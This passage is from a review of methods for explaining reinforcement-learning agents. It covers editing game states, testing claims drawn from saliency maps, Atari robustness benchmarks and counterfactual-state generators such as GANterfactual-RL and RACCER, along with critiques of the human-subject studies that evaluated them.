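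| Change before play begins | Benchmark agent's reward, relative to the baseline agent in the normal game |
|---|---|
| Add one vertical line segment | 94% |
| Start the player on a random free tile | 90% |
| Fill one to four line segments | 77% |
| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

The baseline agent did worst when segments were already filled or the player started somewhere new. It mostly stood still, and many episodes ended before it had crossed a single segment. In one example, filling one segment cut its reward by a factor of ten, even though this left it slightly closer to finishing the level. The benchmark agents earned 77% and 90% of the normal reward under these two changes, so extra difficulty can't explain the baseline agent's drop in reward.

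The 14% is strange because removing enemies should make the game easier. Training may have gone wrong for that agent. Whatever the cause, its score is not a reliable estimate of what a good player could earn with fewer enemies.

The agent also overestimated its future reward in the off-policy and unreachable states, while its errors in the normal game were small and about as often too high as too low. The larger the overestimate, the less reward the agent earned. Some of this pattern is nearly automatic, because Witty and colleagues compared the estimate with the reward the agent went on to collect. If the agent freezes, even an accurate estimate of what a competent player would earn counts as too high.

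The agent trained with 50 random opening actions earned almost twice as much reward as the baseline agent, both from the human players' positions and in all five kinds of unreachable state. With one enemy moved, it came close to the benchmark agent. Smaller networks also helped somewhat, while training until rewards stopped improving made performance slightly worse. So unreachability alone doesn't determine whether a policy breaks down in a state. These were 2018 networks in one deterministic game, and an agent that sees more variety in training may cope much better.

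This matters for any explanation that uses the network's value estimates. Iyer and colleagues' object score, for example, is the drop in estimated value after an edit. If filling a segment leaves the estimate at 20 while the reward the agent collects falls from 20 to 2, the segment's score is 0. That correctly describes the agent's prediction, but anyone who concluded that the segment doesn't affect the agent's play would be badly wrong. Researchers can catch this mistake with an editable simulator by letting the game run on and counting the reward.

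### Testing what saliency maps suggest

Atrey and colleagues used Toybox to test claims that people had drawn from saliency maps. They argue that a blurred or masked frame doesn't result from any hidden state, so the network's function may not be well defined there. They distinguish three classes of intervention:

- A distortion changes only the pixels, such as by adding noise too faint for people to notice.
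- A semantics-preserving intervention changes the pixels and the game state but keeps the concept under test. Reflecting the bricks in Breakout, for example, keeps the tunnel through them.
- A fat-hand intervention also changes the concept under test, usually by accident. Teleporting the player to a new position can do this.

The last two classes depend on which concept the researcher has in mind. A reflection preserves "there is a tunnel" but not "there is a tunnel on the right", and the network may be using the second. Atrey and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's concepts may differ from people's.

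They also surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 papers, that were based on saliency maps. All 46 treated highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. One concerned an agent that seemed to have memorised its route in Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers added a pellet beside the route, and the agent ignored it. Other claims would be hard to test, such as one that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

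To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues rewrite them in the standard form "a concept is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour". They tested three such claims on agents trained with A2C, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

In Breakout, a ball that gets through a gap, or tunnel, in the wall of bricks can bounce along the top and destroy many bricks quickly. The saliency map highlighted such a tunnel, which suggests that the agent recognises tunnels and aims at them. If so, the highlight should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and the highlight weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore it. They concluded that the highlight depends heavily on location.

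In the game Amidar, the saliency map highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player, so perhaps the agent uses the score to track its place on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change reduced the agent's reward by a different amount, but the score's saliency stayed much the same. For object-based maps, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were 0.27, 0.14, 0.04 and 0.12.

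The paper's main text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Neither is strong evidence, because the usual p-values are valid only for independent observations, and successive moments in a game aren't independent. The sizes of the correlations are more informative. Even the largest accounts for only about 7.5% of the variance, so saliency was a poor guide to how much a change would hurt.

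The experiment is good evidence that the agent responds to the displayed score, since only the score changed. It doesn't show what the agent uses the score for. In normal play, the score reflects the segments the player has filled, so a half-finished board with a score of zero can't occur. The agent may have been using the score to track its progress, or the unfamiliar combination may have disrupted the network.

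In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed to be more salient, which suggests that the agent watches for nearby enemies to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues measured enemies' distance from the player and their saliency over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer and further away. The table gives their results for object-based maps. A negative number means closer enemies were more salient.

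| Enemy | Normal play: slope, correlation | After moving the enemy: slope, correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.001, −0.036 | −0.001, −0.001 |
| 2 | −0.001, −0.298 | 0.013, 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.004, 0.119 | −0.008, −0.022 |
| 4 | −0.008, −0.275 | −0.011, −0.028 |
| 5 | 0.001, 0.047 | −0.033, −0.063 |

The correlation of −0.298 for enemy 2 probably has a misplaced decimal point, because its reported p-value of 0.35 fits a correlation of about −0.03 over 1,000 frames. If so, only enemy 4 showed much of the expected pattern in normal play. That pattern disappeared when the researchers moved the enemy.

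With blur-based maps, closer enemies were more salient for all five enemies in normal play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. After the researchers moved the enemies, only enemy 1 still showed a significant effect, of −0.13. This illustrates their point better than the table does, because people would have seen a real pattern in normal play that mostly disappeared under intervention. However, the test was not very sensitive. The reported figures for enemy 2 imply only about 110 measurements, too few to rule out a true correlation of 0.2 in either direction.

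### What a failed prediction shows

Atrey and colleagues assume that a policy which has learned a concept should respond to it the same way after a semantics-preserving change. But many of their altered states are unreachable, and Witty and colleagues had found that a network can fail completely in such states. If the highlight doesn't follow the tunnel, the agent may never have recognised tunnels, or it may recognise them on ordinary boards but fail on boards with shifted bricks.

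How much a failed prediction counts against an explanation depends on how likely a breakdown was. Suppose the policy breaks down in the altered state with probability b, and the prediction then fails whether or not the explanation is right. If the policy doesn't break down, suppose a correct explanation always predicts correctly and a wrong one fails 90% of the time. A failed prediction is then

[b + 0.9(1 − b)] / b

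times as likely if the explanation is wrong as if it is right. When b is 0.1, the ratio is 9.1, so someone who began with even odds should now be 90% confident that the explanation is wrong. When b is 0.7, the ratio is only 1.4, and confidence rises from 50% to just 58%.

A likely breakdown makes a failed prediction uninformative, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from a successful one. If b is the probability of a breakdown, a correct explanation predicts successfully with probability 1 − b and a wrong one with probability 0.1(1 − b), so a success favours the explanation by 10 to 1 whatever b is.

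One way to estimate b is to check whether the agent still plays competently in the altered state. Foley and colleagues did this, in effect, when they tested the tunnel claim using the agent's behaviour instead of its saliency maps. For every brick in Breakout, they removed the rest of its column and measured how long the agent took to hit it and complete the tunnel. The median time ranged from 17 to 400 steps. The agents kept returning the ball but sent it to the same places whatever the board looked like. One tended to send it to the right side of the screen, and another, trained for longer, tended to send it to the centre.

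This is stronger evidence against tunnel-aiming than the saliency result, because the agents were still playing. Some of the boards were also fairly ordinary, since normal play can leave the remaining brick in the top row by digging upwards. For that brick to be in a lower row, the ball would have had to get above an otherwise intact wall.

The same agents coped well with another unusual change. Foley and colleagues launched the ball at 72 different angles, and the agent with more training cleared the level at least once from nearly all of them, including angles it may never have encountered in training. Neither agent scored when the ball started horizontally, but no policy could have, because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounces between the side walls forever. A researcher who didn't examine the game might have blamed the agents.

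Passing a test is strong evidence for an explanation only if a wrong explanation would probably have failed. Tosch and colleagues placed Amidar's enemies close to the player to see whether an agent had learned to avoid them, and the agent did surprisingly well. However, it was using the jump button, which lets the player pass enemies, at the start of the game. When they disabled jumping, the player died quickly under every rule for enemy movement except the timetable used in training. They suggest that the agent had memorised the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid enemies.

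### Separating features that always occur together

Despite these difficulties, researchers sometimes need to test unreachable states, because some explanations differ only in their predictions for those states. With the two sensors on one door, for example, nobody can find out which sensor the agent follows until the sensors disagree.

Reachable off-policy states often differ from the agent's own states in too many ways at once. A position from a human player's game differs from those in the agent's games in the player's location, the filled segments, the enemies and the score. If the agent fails there, any of these could be the cause. Witty and colleagues therefore argue for editing a single component of the hidden state, even though the resulting state is often unreachable.

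In Pong, the opponent's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the heights of the paddle and the ball are closely related. Importance maps for trained agents highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agent appears to watch everything relevant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work which found that such agents use the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height. Hiding the opponent or changing how it moves makes the agents play worse.

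Blüml and colleagues make this kind of change with a tool that edits the original games. As *HackAtari* (2024) describes, researchers identify which memory cells hold each object's properties, then overwrite those cells as the game runs. In one game, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars. In Pong, the tool reads the ball's horizontal speed and, while the ball is heading towards the agent, keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value, so the opponent stands still.

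A lower score in this version could mean that the agent uses the shortcut or that its play has broken down more generally. Recording where the agent moves its paddle would help to distinguish the two. If the paddle goes where the opponent's position would suggest, the agent is probably using the shortcut, since a general breakdown is unlikely to produce that particular mistake. If the paddle wanders or freezes, the test provides little evidence about which object the agent follows.

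If a reachable state can separate two features, as in the cross-shaped grid of Weltevrede and colleagues, it is the better choice because a breakdown is less likely. Unreachable states are worth the risk when nothing else separates the features. The result then shows what the network responds to, and perhaps how the agent would behave after a fault such as a loose sensor wire, but not how the agent behaves in normal operation.

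A well-known study outside reinforcement learning used unreachable states successfully. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on records of Othello games to predict legal moves, to learn whether it kept track of the board or relied on surface patterns in the move sequences. They found what looked like a representation of the board inside the network, edited it to change a disc, and checked whether the model now predicted the moves that were legal on the edited board. It largely did, even for boards that could not arise through legal play.

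Those boards are useful because no game record leads to them, so the model can't have memorised which moves usually follow. The model could have broken down on such boards, but its predictions succeeded, so that possibility doesn't undermine the result. The comparison with game-playing agents is limited because the researchers edited the network's internal activity rather than its input, and the model learned by predicting recorded moves rather than by collecting rewards.

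### Larger tests since 2025

Blüml and colleagues extended this approach to 17 Atari games. They tested several types of agent on the original games and on about 30 altered versions, most of them meant to be easier. In one version of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, all the cars stand still. Every type of agent did worse overall on the altered games.

To check that the changes made the games easier, they recruited more than 120 people online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, then played an altered version for 15. People improved on 13 of the 15 games tested. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that play directly from the screen, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

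Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The human results are good evidence against the explanation that the altered games are harder, but they don't rule out the possibility that the agents fail in unfamiliar states generally. People could learn during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. The researchers also chose these 15 alterations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results don't show how often agents fail on simpler games in general.

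Changes of colour barely affected agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, but most changes to the gameplay still lowered their performance. Unfamiliar images therefore can't be the whole problem, although unfamiliar combinations of positions still could be. A drop in performance also doesn't show which shortcut an agent uses. There is a specific account of the shortcut for Pong, but not for many other games.

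In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules as well as the state. In Kangaroo, for example, researchers can move the ladders, which HackAtari couldn't do because the ladders' positions aren't stored in the console's memory. The team trained agents on 15 of the original games and tested them on altered versions without further training. Performance fell for most of the changes, and on several games, changing only the appearance of objects made agents that play from pixels fail.

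JAXtari is also fast enough to train an agent from pixels for 100 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor. This makes it practical to train a benchmark agent for every alteration, as Witty and colleagues did for five. The comparisons that Delfosse and colleagues recommend use only agents trained on the original games, so they don't show how well an agent could do on each altered version.

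Researchers also can't use a rewritten game to test an existing agent directly. Delfosse and colleagues report that small differences in timing or random numbers prevent policies from transferring between simulators, so the agent has to be trained in the same simulator used to test it. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* instead reproduces the console itself. The reproduction's memory and screen matched those of a standard emulator exactly on all 64 games tested, so an agent trained on that emulator should see the same frames. The reproduction also estimates how each byte of the cartridge program and memory affects each pixel, which could help researchers decide what to edit.

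Delfosse and colleagues warn that some rule changes alter the goal or the best policy, which makes comparisons ambiguous. For example, one option in JAXtari turns bonuses into penalties. An agent that keeps collecting them will score badly, but it may have learned the original game well. Experiments that change only the state avoid this problem.

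## Counterfactual states and studies with people

To produce a counterfactual explanation, someone names an action that the agent did not take, and a program looks for a similar state in which the agent would take it. Researchers who edit a game's state work in the opposite order, choosing a change and then seeing what the agent does. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Pac-Man agent that takes a detour to a pill in the corner. If the agent goes straight to the pill in a picture without the nearby ghost, it was probably avoiding the ghost. If it still takes the detour, it may not have learned the shorter path.

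If the agent takes action a in state s, a counterfactual state for another action a′ is a state s′ with π(s′) = a′ that differs from s as little as possible. This definition doesn't require that the environment can produce s′. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers can't simply adopt the definition from work on classifiers, because an agent makes decisions in sequence and has goals. They also warn that explanations proposing unrealistic changes waste people's time and erode their trust.

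### Drawing a convincing picture

Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, wanted counterfactual frames that look as if the game had drawn them. Filling in one region of a frame, or swapping it with part of another frame, easily breaks the rules of a game, so they trained a network to redraw the whole frame. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, kept the design and tested it more thoroughly. It has these parts:

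1. The agent's own network turns the current frame and the three before it into 256 numbers, z. Its last layer turns z into action probabilities, π(z).
2. An encoder E compresses the current frame s to 16 numbers. A discriminator D tries to predict the action probabilities from these numbers, and the encoder learns to keep D as uncertain as possible.
3. A generator G redraws the frame from E(s) and the action probabilities.
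4. A Wasserstein autoencoder, another pair of networks, maps z to a space of 128 numbers and back. Ordinary autoencoders leave "holes" in such a space, meaning points that decode to nothing sensible, and this type leaves fewer.

Training minimises the sum of four losses, each averaged over the frames:

- L_AE = ‖G(E(s), π(z)) − s‖², the error in the redrawn frame
- L_D = ‖D(E(s)) − π(z)‖², the discriminator's error
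- L_Adv = −λH(D(E(s))), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty
- L_WAE, the autoencoder's error in reproducing z, plus a penalty that keeps its space well behaved

Without the discriminator, G could redraw the frame from E(s) alone, and changing the action probabilities would then leave the picture unchanged. A larger λ produces bigger changes but also more distorted pictures.

To explain a decision, the program starts at the point w₀ that represents z in the 128-number space. It looks for a nearby point w that minimises

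‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(w, a′))

where π(w, a′) is the probability of a′ after decoding w. The generator then combines the new action probabilities with the original E(s) to draw the counterfactual frame.

None of this guarantees that the game can produce the result. One published picture, from the game Seaquest, shows two submarines, although no training frame contained more than one. Small objects such as shots sometimes disappear. The agent also might not choose a′ if it saw the picture, because the search makes a′ likely for the decoded point w, but a different network generates the picture and the program never shows it to the agent.

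### Aiming the generator at the action

Huber and colleagues closed part of this gap with a simpler design that treats the problem as image translation, like turning a photograph of horses into one of zebras. They group frames by the action the agent takes, such as going left or going right, and train a network to translate frames from one group to another.

The network is a StarGAN, an existing design for translating between many groups. Its generator G(s, a′) receives the frame and the desired action directly. Its discriminator has two outputs, a score D_src for how real a frame looks and a prediction D_cls of the agent's action. The generator minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

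- −D_src(G(s, a′)), so that the new frame looks real
- −log D_cls(a′ | G(s, a′)), so that it looks like a frame in which the agent takes a′
- ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁, so that translating the frame to a′ and back to a restores the original, which discourages unnecessary changes

The training frames come from the agent's own play, with 20% of actions chosen at random. The researchers drop the frames in which the action was random, remove duplicates and keep the same number of frames for each action. For one agent, this preparation raised the success rate from 45% to 59%.

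A generated frame counts as a success here if the agent takes the target action when it receives the frame. Huber and colleagues call the success rate "validity", but it doesn't measure whether the game can produce the frames. They compared their generator with the earlier one on two Space Invaders agents and on three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards.

| Agent | GANterfactual-RL | Generator of Olson and colleagues |
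|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, normal rewards | 59% | 28% |
| Pac-Man, rewards only for power pills | 49% | 20% |
| Pac-Man, rewards for avoiding ghosts | 46% | 20% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% |
| Space Invaders, can't see its own ship | 53% | 17% |

The Pac-Man agents have five actions and the Space Invaders agents six, so a random action would match the target 20% or 17% of the time. Four of the five rates for the older generator are about that low. The newer generator does much better but still often fails, probably because D_cls only imitates the agent, so a frame can satisfy D_cls without changing the agent's decision.

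These rates also depend on the use of copied frames. The agents need four successive frames, but both generators produce only one, so Huber and colleagues copied it four times. Four identical frames show no movement, and the game may never produce that sequence even if the single frame is perfect. Some of the failures could therefore come from the copying.

The realism term pushes the generated frames towards the training frames, all of which are reachable, but a realistic frame can still show an unreachable state. In Gymnasium's Taxi, no episode contains a passenger waiting at their own destination, but nobody could tell that from a picture of the state.

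### What people made of the pictures

Olson and colleagues first tested how realistic the generated images looked. Thirty people who were not experts in machine learning played Space Invaders for five minutes, then rated 30 images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Ten images came from the game, ten from the generator and ten from a stripped-down version of the generator. The average ratings were 4.97 for the game, 4.00 for the generator and 1.93 for the stripped-down version.

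The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.458), but this doesn't show that they are equally realistic, and a gap of almost a full point on a six-point scale is fairly large. The 2019 paper reports the same ratings. In its study, people also rated their own understanding of the agent before and after seeing ten counterfactual frames. This rating rose for 15 people, fell for 8 and stayed the same for 7 (p = 0.098), which is weak evidence of a benefit even if people can judge their own understanding.

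The second study gave participants an objective task. Olson and colleagues trained two Space Invaders agents with similar average scores, a normal one and a flawed one that couldn't see the region containing its own ship. Sixty participants watched a video of each agent and guessed which one had a malfunction and what it couldn't see. They then looked at explanations of ten decisions by each agent, marked which objects the agent seemed to pay attention to, saw a chart of their own answers, and guessed again.

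Half of the participants saw generated frames. The other half saw real frames, which the program found by searching 25 million steps of play for the most similar moment at which the agent had acted differently. Both groups also saw highlights of what had changed.

| | Generated frames: before, after | Real frames: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent | 57%, 90% | 63%, 47% |
| Picked the normal agent | 33%, 7% | 30%, 30% |
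| Couldn't tell | 10%, 3% | 7%, 23% |
| Also named the flaw | 0%, 60% | 0%, 17% |

Guessing both the agent and the flaw at random would succeed 12.5% of the time, so the real frames barely helped anyone name the flaw. The paper reports the real-frame group's change as a significant improvement in one place (p = 0.0009) and an insignificant decline in another (p = 0.1432), but the counts show a decline. The difference between the groups, 27 of 30 people against 14 of 30, is still very unlikely to be chance.

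The generated frames differed little from the original by design, while the real frames were often very different. Some real frames had many more or fewer aliens, and some came from just after the game had reset, so people couldn't tell which difference mattered. The study therefore shows the value of small changes, but not that reachable frames make worse explanations than generated ones. It leaves open how people would do with frames that are both close to the original and possible, such as those Atrey and colleagues made by editing the simulator.

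The success rates that Huber and colleagues measured make this result more surprising. People used the older generator's pictures to find the flawed agent 90% of the time, even though the agents seldom took the intended action when given such pictures. The encoder removes whatever predicts the agent's action and keeps the rest, so a ship that doesn't influence the action stays where it is. People could spot the flaw because the ship didn't move in any explanation of the flawed agent, even though the statement that came with each picture, "the agent would move right here", was probably false most of the time.

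Olson and colleagues used λ = 50 for most agents but 100 for the flawed one, to make the changes visible. The higher value makes the generator redraw more of the frame, which may also have helped people by giving them a clue that came from the generator and not from the agent.

### From finding a flaw to understanding a strategy

Huber and colleagues set a harder task with their three Pac-Man agents. They recruited 90 people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 81 after excluding those who had ignored the explanations, given nonsensical answers or rushed. Everyone saw five typical states for each agent and the actions it took. A control group of 30 saw nothing else, 28 people also saw counterfactual frames from the older generator, and 23 also saw frames from the newer one. All participants then chose the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, for a maximum of 3 points.

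The control group averaged 0.8 points, the older generator's group 1.18 and the newer generator's group 1.65. The newer generator's group scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.001) and the older generator's group (p = 0.038). In a similar earlier study with saliency maps, participants earned 37% of the possible points, and the maps didn't help.

The exclusions removed seven people from the newer generator's group and none from the control group, partly because the control group had no explanations to ignore. If the seven were careless, leaving them out makes the explanations look more helpful than they were. But even if all seven had scored zero, the group's average would have been about 1.27, so the exclusions can't account for the whole advantage over the control.

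Understanding the agents better did not help participants choose between them. When asked which agent would score more points or survive longer, the groups did about equally well. Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing correctly also requires knowing the game. People tend to assume that an agent that survives longer scores more, but in Pac-Man an aggressive agent can earn more by eating ghosts.

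The explanations didn't improve people's satisfaction either. On a five-point scale, the control group averaged 3.77 and the older generator's group 3.20 (p = 0.004). For the newer generator, a one-sided test of whether its group was more satisfied than the control gave p = 0.996, and a value that close to 1 suggests that the group was less satisfied. Several participants complained about visual artefacts.

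The study scored participants' answers against the reward each agent was trained on. An agent rewarded only for power pills presumably acts to get them, but the researchers didn't test this, for example by moving the pills in the game. The results therefore show only that participants got better at guessing how the agent was trained.

### Searching along the agent's possible actions

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, object that a generator only makes the new state look similar to the original. States that look almost the same can be many actions apart, for instance because a wall separates them, and states that look quite different may be one action apart. RACCER therefore looks for a sequence of actions A that leads from the present state x to a state x′ in which the agent would take a′, instead of editing the state. The result is advice about the future ("if you go around the tree,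 the agent will shoot") rather than a claim about what would have happened in a different past.

RACCER scores a sequence on three costs. Lower is better for all of them, despite their names:

- Reachability, R = the number of actions in A, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- Fidelity, F = 1 − the product of the probabilities of the actions in A, where a softmax of the agent's Q-values supplies each probability. This is a different use of "fidelity" from the rate at which a surrogate matches a policy.
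- Stochastic certainty, S = 1 − P(the agent takes a′ after A). The program estimates this by running the sequence 10 times in the simulator and counting.

The fidelity term is included because the agent may never go to some reachable states. Suppose an agent has to fetch either a red or a blue key before opening a door, and it prefers the blue one. The explanation "The agent would go to the door if it had the red key" describes a state that some policy can reach, but it misleads anyone who wants to know what this agent does.

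The softmax only approximates the policy, though. If two actions have Q-values of 5 and 4, the softmax gives the better one a probability of 0.73, but an agent that always takes the highest-valued action takes it every time. After five such choices, F is 1 − 0.73⁵, or about 0.79, even though the agent would certainly follow that path. A high F can therefore mean either that the agent wouldn't follow the path or that its options are close in value.

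The program combines the costs as L = αR + βF + γS and searches a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is an action. In each of 300 rounds, it follows the most promising branches to the edge of the tree, while giving some preference to branches it has rarely tried. It then tries every action there, scores the new states and passes the scores back to the root. If an action has a random outcome, the program samples from the possible results. At the end, it discards every state in which the agent doesn't take a′ and returns the best remaining state. The paper describes this as minimising L but lists all three weights as −1. Minimising L with those weights would reward long and unlikely paths, so the program presumably maximises it.

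### What "reachable" costs

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in two small environments. In Stochastic GridWorld, an agent on a 5-by-5 grid must line up with a dragon and shoot it. Trees and walls block the middle column and can grow back. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid on which icy squares sometimes stop it from moving. The agents had been trained until they stopped improving.

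| Measure | GridWorld: GANterfactual-RL, RACCER | Frozen Lake: GANterfactual-RL, RACCER |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a counterfactual | 100%, 75.4% | 100%, 80.75% |
| State follows the game's rules | 76%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Agent takes the target action | 58%, 100% | 46%, 100% |
| R | 0.98, 0.13 | 1.0, 0.15 |
| F | 1.0, 0.79 | 1.0, 0.60 |
| S | 0.99, 0.18 | 1.0, 0.08 |

In Frozen Lake, the results for realism and reachability differed. Every state that GANterfactual-RL produced met the rules, which required only an agent and a goal on the grid. But R was 1.0, the worst possible value, which the researchers assign when a search of up to 20 actions from the current state doesn't find the counterfactual. Such a state may still be reachable by a longer path or from a different starting state.

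RACCER scores better on R, F and S partly because it optimises them, while the other method was trained to do something else. Its perfect rates in the second and third rows also follow from its design, because it only visits states that the simulator produces and then discards those with the wrong action. As a result, it sometimes finds nothing. It failed in 123 of 500 GridWorld cases, but in 80 of those a well-trained agent would never take the target action, which leaves 43 genuine misses (8.6%). In Frozen Lake, 72 of the 77 failures were impossible requests, which leaves 5 misses in 400 cases (1.25%).

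When agents had trained for only a tenth of the time, RACCER still produced only realistic states, but GANterfactual-RL's share of realistic states in GridWorld fell from 76% to 47%. Gajcin and Dusparic had predicted such a decline because a partly trained agent acts somewhat randomly, which makes the groups of frames the generator translates between harder to tell apart.

RACCER guarantees that its counterfactual states are reachable from the present state, which is stricter than being reachable from some start state. In Taxi, the destination never changes during an episode. Often the most natural explanation for why a taxi drives left is that it would drive right if the passenger wanted to go to Green. That state is common and reachable from some start state, but no sequence of actions leads to it from the present one, so RACCER could never produce it. RACCER also couldn't produce Pac-Man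 without the ghost, unless some sequence of moves removes the ghost.

*Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) widens the definition of a counterfactual to include "backward" states as well as those ahead of the agent. Backward states are those that would have come about if the agent had acted differently earlier or chance events had gone another way. The thesis adds two search algorithms, RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind, which repeatedly vary and select candidate explanations. In a simulated bike-sharing system, these methods produced more realistic explanations than the alternatives but did not handle the large number of possible actions well. The number of three-step paths in a tree grows from 216 with 6 actions to a million with 100.

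### Does reachability help people?

Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER with 153 people recruited through the website Prolific, and 121 of them passed the attention checks. Each participant studied two GridWorld agents, one that avoided heavily penalized actions and one that finished as fast as possible. For each agent, participants saw ten states, each with the agent's action and two counterfactual states, then predicted the agent's action in ten new states. The 63 people who saw RACCER's counterfactuals were right 76.19% of the time, and the 58 who saw GANterfactual-RL's were right 70.94% of the time (p = 0.0185).

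That is about one more correct answer in 20, and reachability may not be the cause. The agent always takes the labelled action in RACCER's states, but in the computer tests it did so in only 58% of GANterfactual-RL's. If the study's examples were similar, people in the second group were learning from many wrong labels and would be expected to predict worse. A generator with correct labels and unreachable states would make a better comparison. The study also had no group without counterfactuals, so we don't know whether either method helps more than just watching the agent.

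The two groups were about equally bad at choosing the right agent for a goal such as keeping costs low. RACCER's group chose correctly 53.17% of the time and the other group 58.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. RACCER's group rated its explanations as significantly more useful, detailed and complete, but not as more trustworthy, reliable or actionable.

Gajcin later ran a study on semifactuals, altered states in which the agent would still take the same action. People rated the explanations highly but showed no significant effect from them on how well they understood the agent. Ratings of an explanation are evidently a poor substitute for testing what people learned from it.

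### Driving the agent somewhere new

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, wanted to prepare people for an agent that starts from different places after deployment than in training. Videos of its normal behaviour don't help much if it takes nearly the same route every time. They reject placing the agent in states drawn uniformly from the whole state space, because many of those states would be unreachable and uninformative. Elashkin and Grumberg had counted such states as an advantage of their region search. The two groups disagree because Frost and colleagues want to help people predict what a deployed agent will do, rather than map its policy as a function.

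Their method acts its way to unfamiliar states:

1. Run the agent in the training environment and pause at a random moment.
2. Let a second policy, the exploration policy, take over for a fixed number of steps and steer to a state that the agent rarely visits.
3. Hand control back to the agent and record what it does.
4. Show people the recordings.

Every recorded state is reachable in the training environment, because a sequence of legal actions led to it. In Taxi, the exploration policy could take the agent to off-policy states but never to any of the 96 unreachable ones. Most of the useful states are deliberately off-policy, which suits the goal as long as the agent might start in them after deployment.

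Frost and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings probably won't help if the deployed agent starts somewhere it couldn't reach in training, or if the rules change everywhere. A local change, such as one missing piece of wall, may do little harm if the agent acts as though the wall were still there.

The experiment used workers on Mechanical Turk and a grid of four connected rooms. A hand-written exploration policy chose a reachable position uniformly at random and walked there, so the experiment tested the value of varied states without also testing a learned explorer. Each participant watched ten recordings and answered ten questions. The recordings were random runs, runs through "critical" states where the agent was most certain of its action, or the new counterfactual runs.

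In the first task, participants saw the agent in a room where it usually fails and chose which of three continuations the agent had produced. In the second, they predicted whether the agent would reach its goal from a given position.

| Recordings | Chose the right continuation (participants) | Predicted success or failure (participants) |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% (10) | 63.15% (19) |
| Critical states | 14.58% (10) | 64.11% (17) |
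| Counterfactual runs | 36.38% (10) | 69.04% (21) |

People shown counterfactual runs did significantly better than both other groups on the first task, but not on the second. Even on the first task, they scored barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. The gap was large because the other two groups scored far below chance. One of the wrong continuations always showed the agent succeeding, and people who had only seen it succeed would naturally choose that one. The counterfactual recordings seem to have corrected this false confidence without teaching people what the agent actually does.

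The groups were also very small, with ten people each. The test room is at the top right in one passage of the paper and at the bottom right in another. Frost and colleagues suggest that developers with more time and knowledge might benefit more than paid participants, which is plausible but untested.

### Changing actions instead of states

Two methods from 2025 avoid invalid inputs by changing only the agent's actions. *Know your Trajectory* (F, Jay and colleagues, 2025) explains a whole route by showing what happens after a deviation. At each state along the route, the program forces an action other than the one the agent took, then lets the policy continue. The environment produces every later state, so all are reachable, although a single forced action can lead somewhere the policy would never go by itself.

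The program first has to choose a route worth explaining. It scores each step as

I(s, a) = [max Q(s, ·) − min Q(s, ·)] × |V(s) / V(goal)|

where V is the agent's estimate of future reward. The first factor is large if a bad choice would be costly, and the second is meant to measure how close the agent is to its goal. A route's score is the average over its steps. In the game LunarLander, the five top-scoring routes earned an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. With the first factor alone, the top five earned 117 and ran to the limit of 1,000 steps.

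Every deviation from the chosen LunarLander route earned less reward. F and colleagues take this as an answer to why the agent took this path and not another. But they pick the route with the best outcome from the top-ranked set before testing deviations, so most alternatives were likely to look worse. The result is evidence that the route was good, but it doesn't show which features of the situation led the policy to take it. The routes also come from all stages of training, so some of their states may be off-policy for the finished agent.

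The abstract describes these rollouts as starting from critical states, but the procedure forces a deviation at every state. The researchers leave identifying the few critical states to future work, and suggest it for fully trained agents, whose routes are so similar that ranking the routes reveals little. They didn't test the explanations on people.

Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, deal with actions that are quantities, such as a dose or an engine's thrust. Two such actions can differ by too little to matter, so the paper defines a distance between sequences of actions. Their program looks for a sequence that leads to a better outcome while staying close to the original, and it can obey constraints, such as following a fixed policy in certain states. They evaluated it on diabetes control and Lunar Lander.

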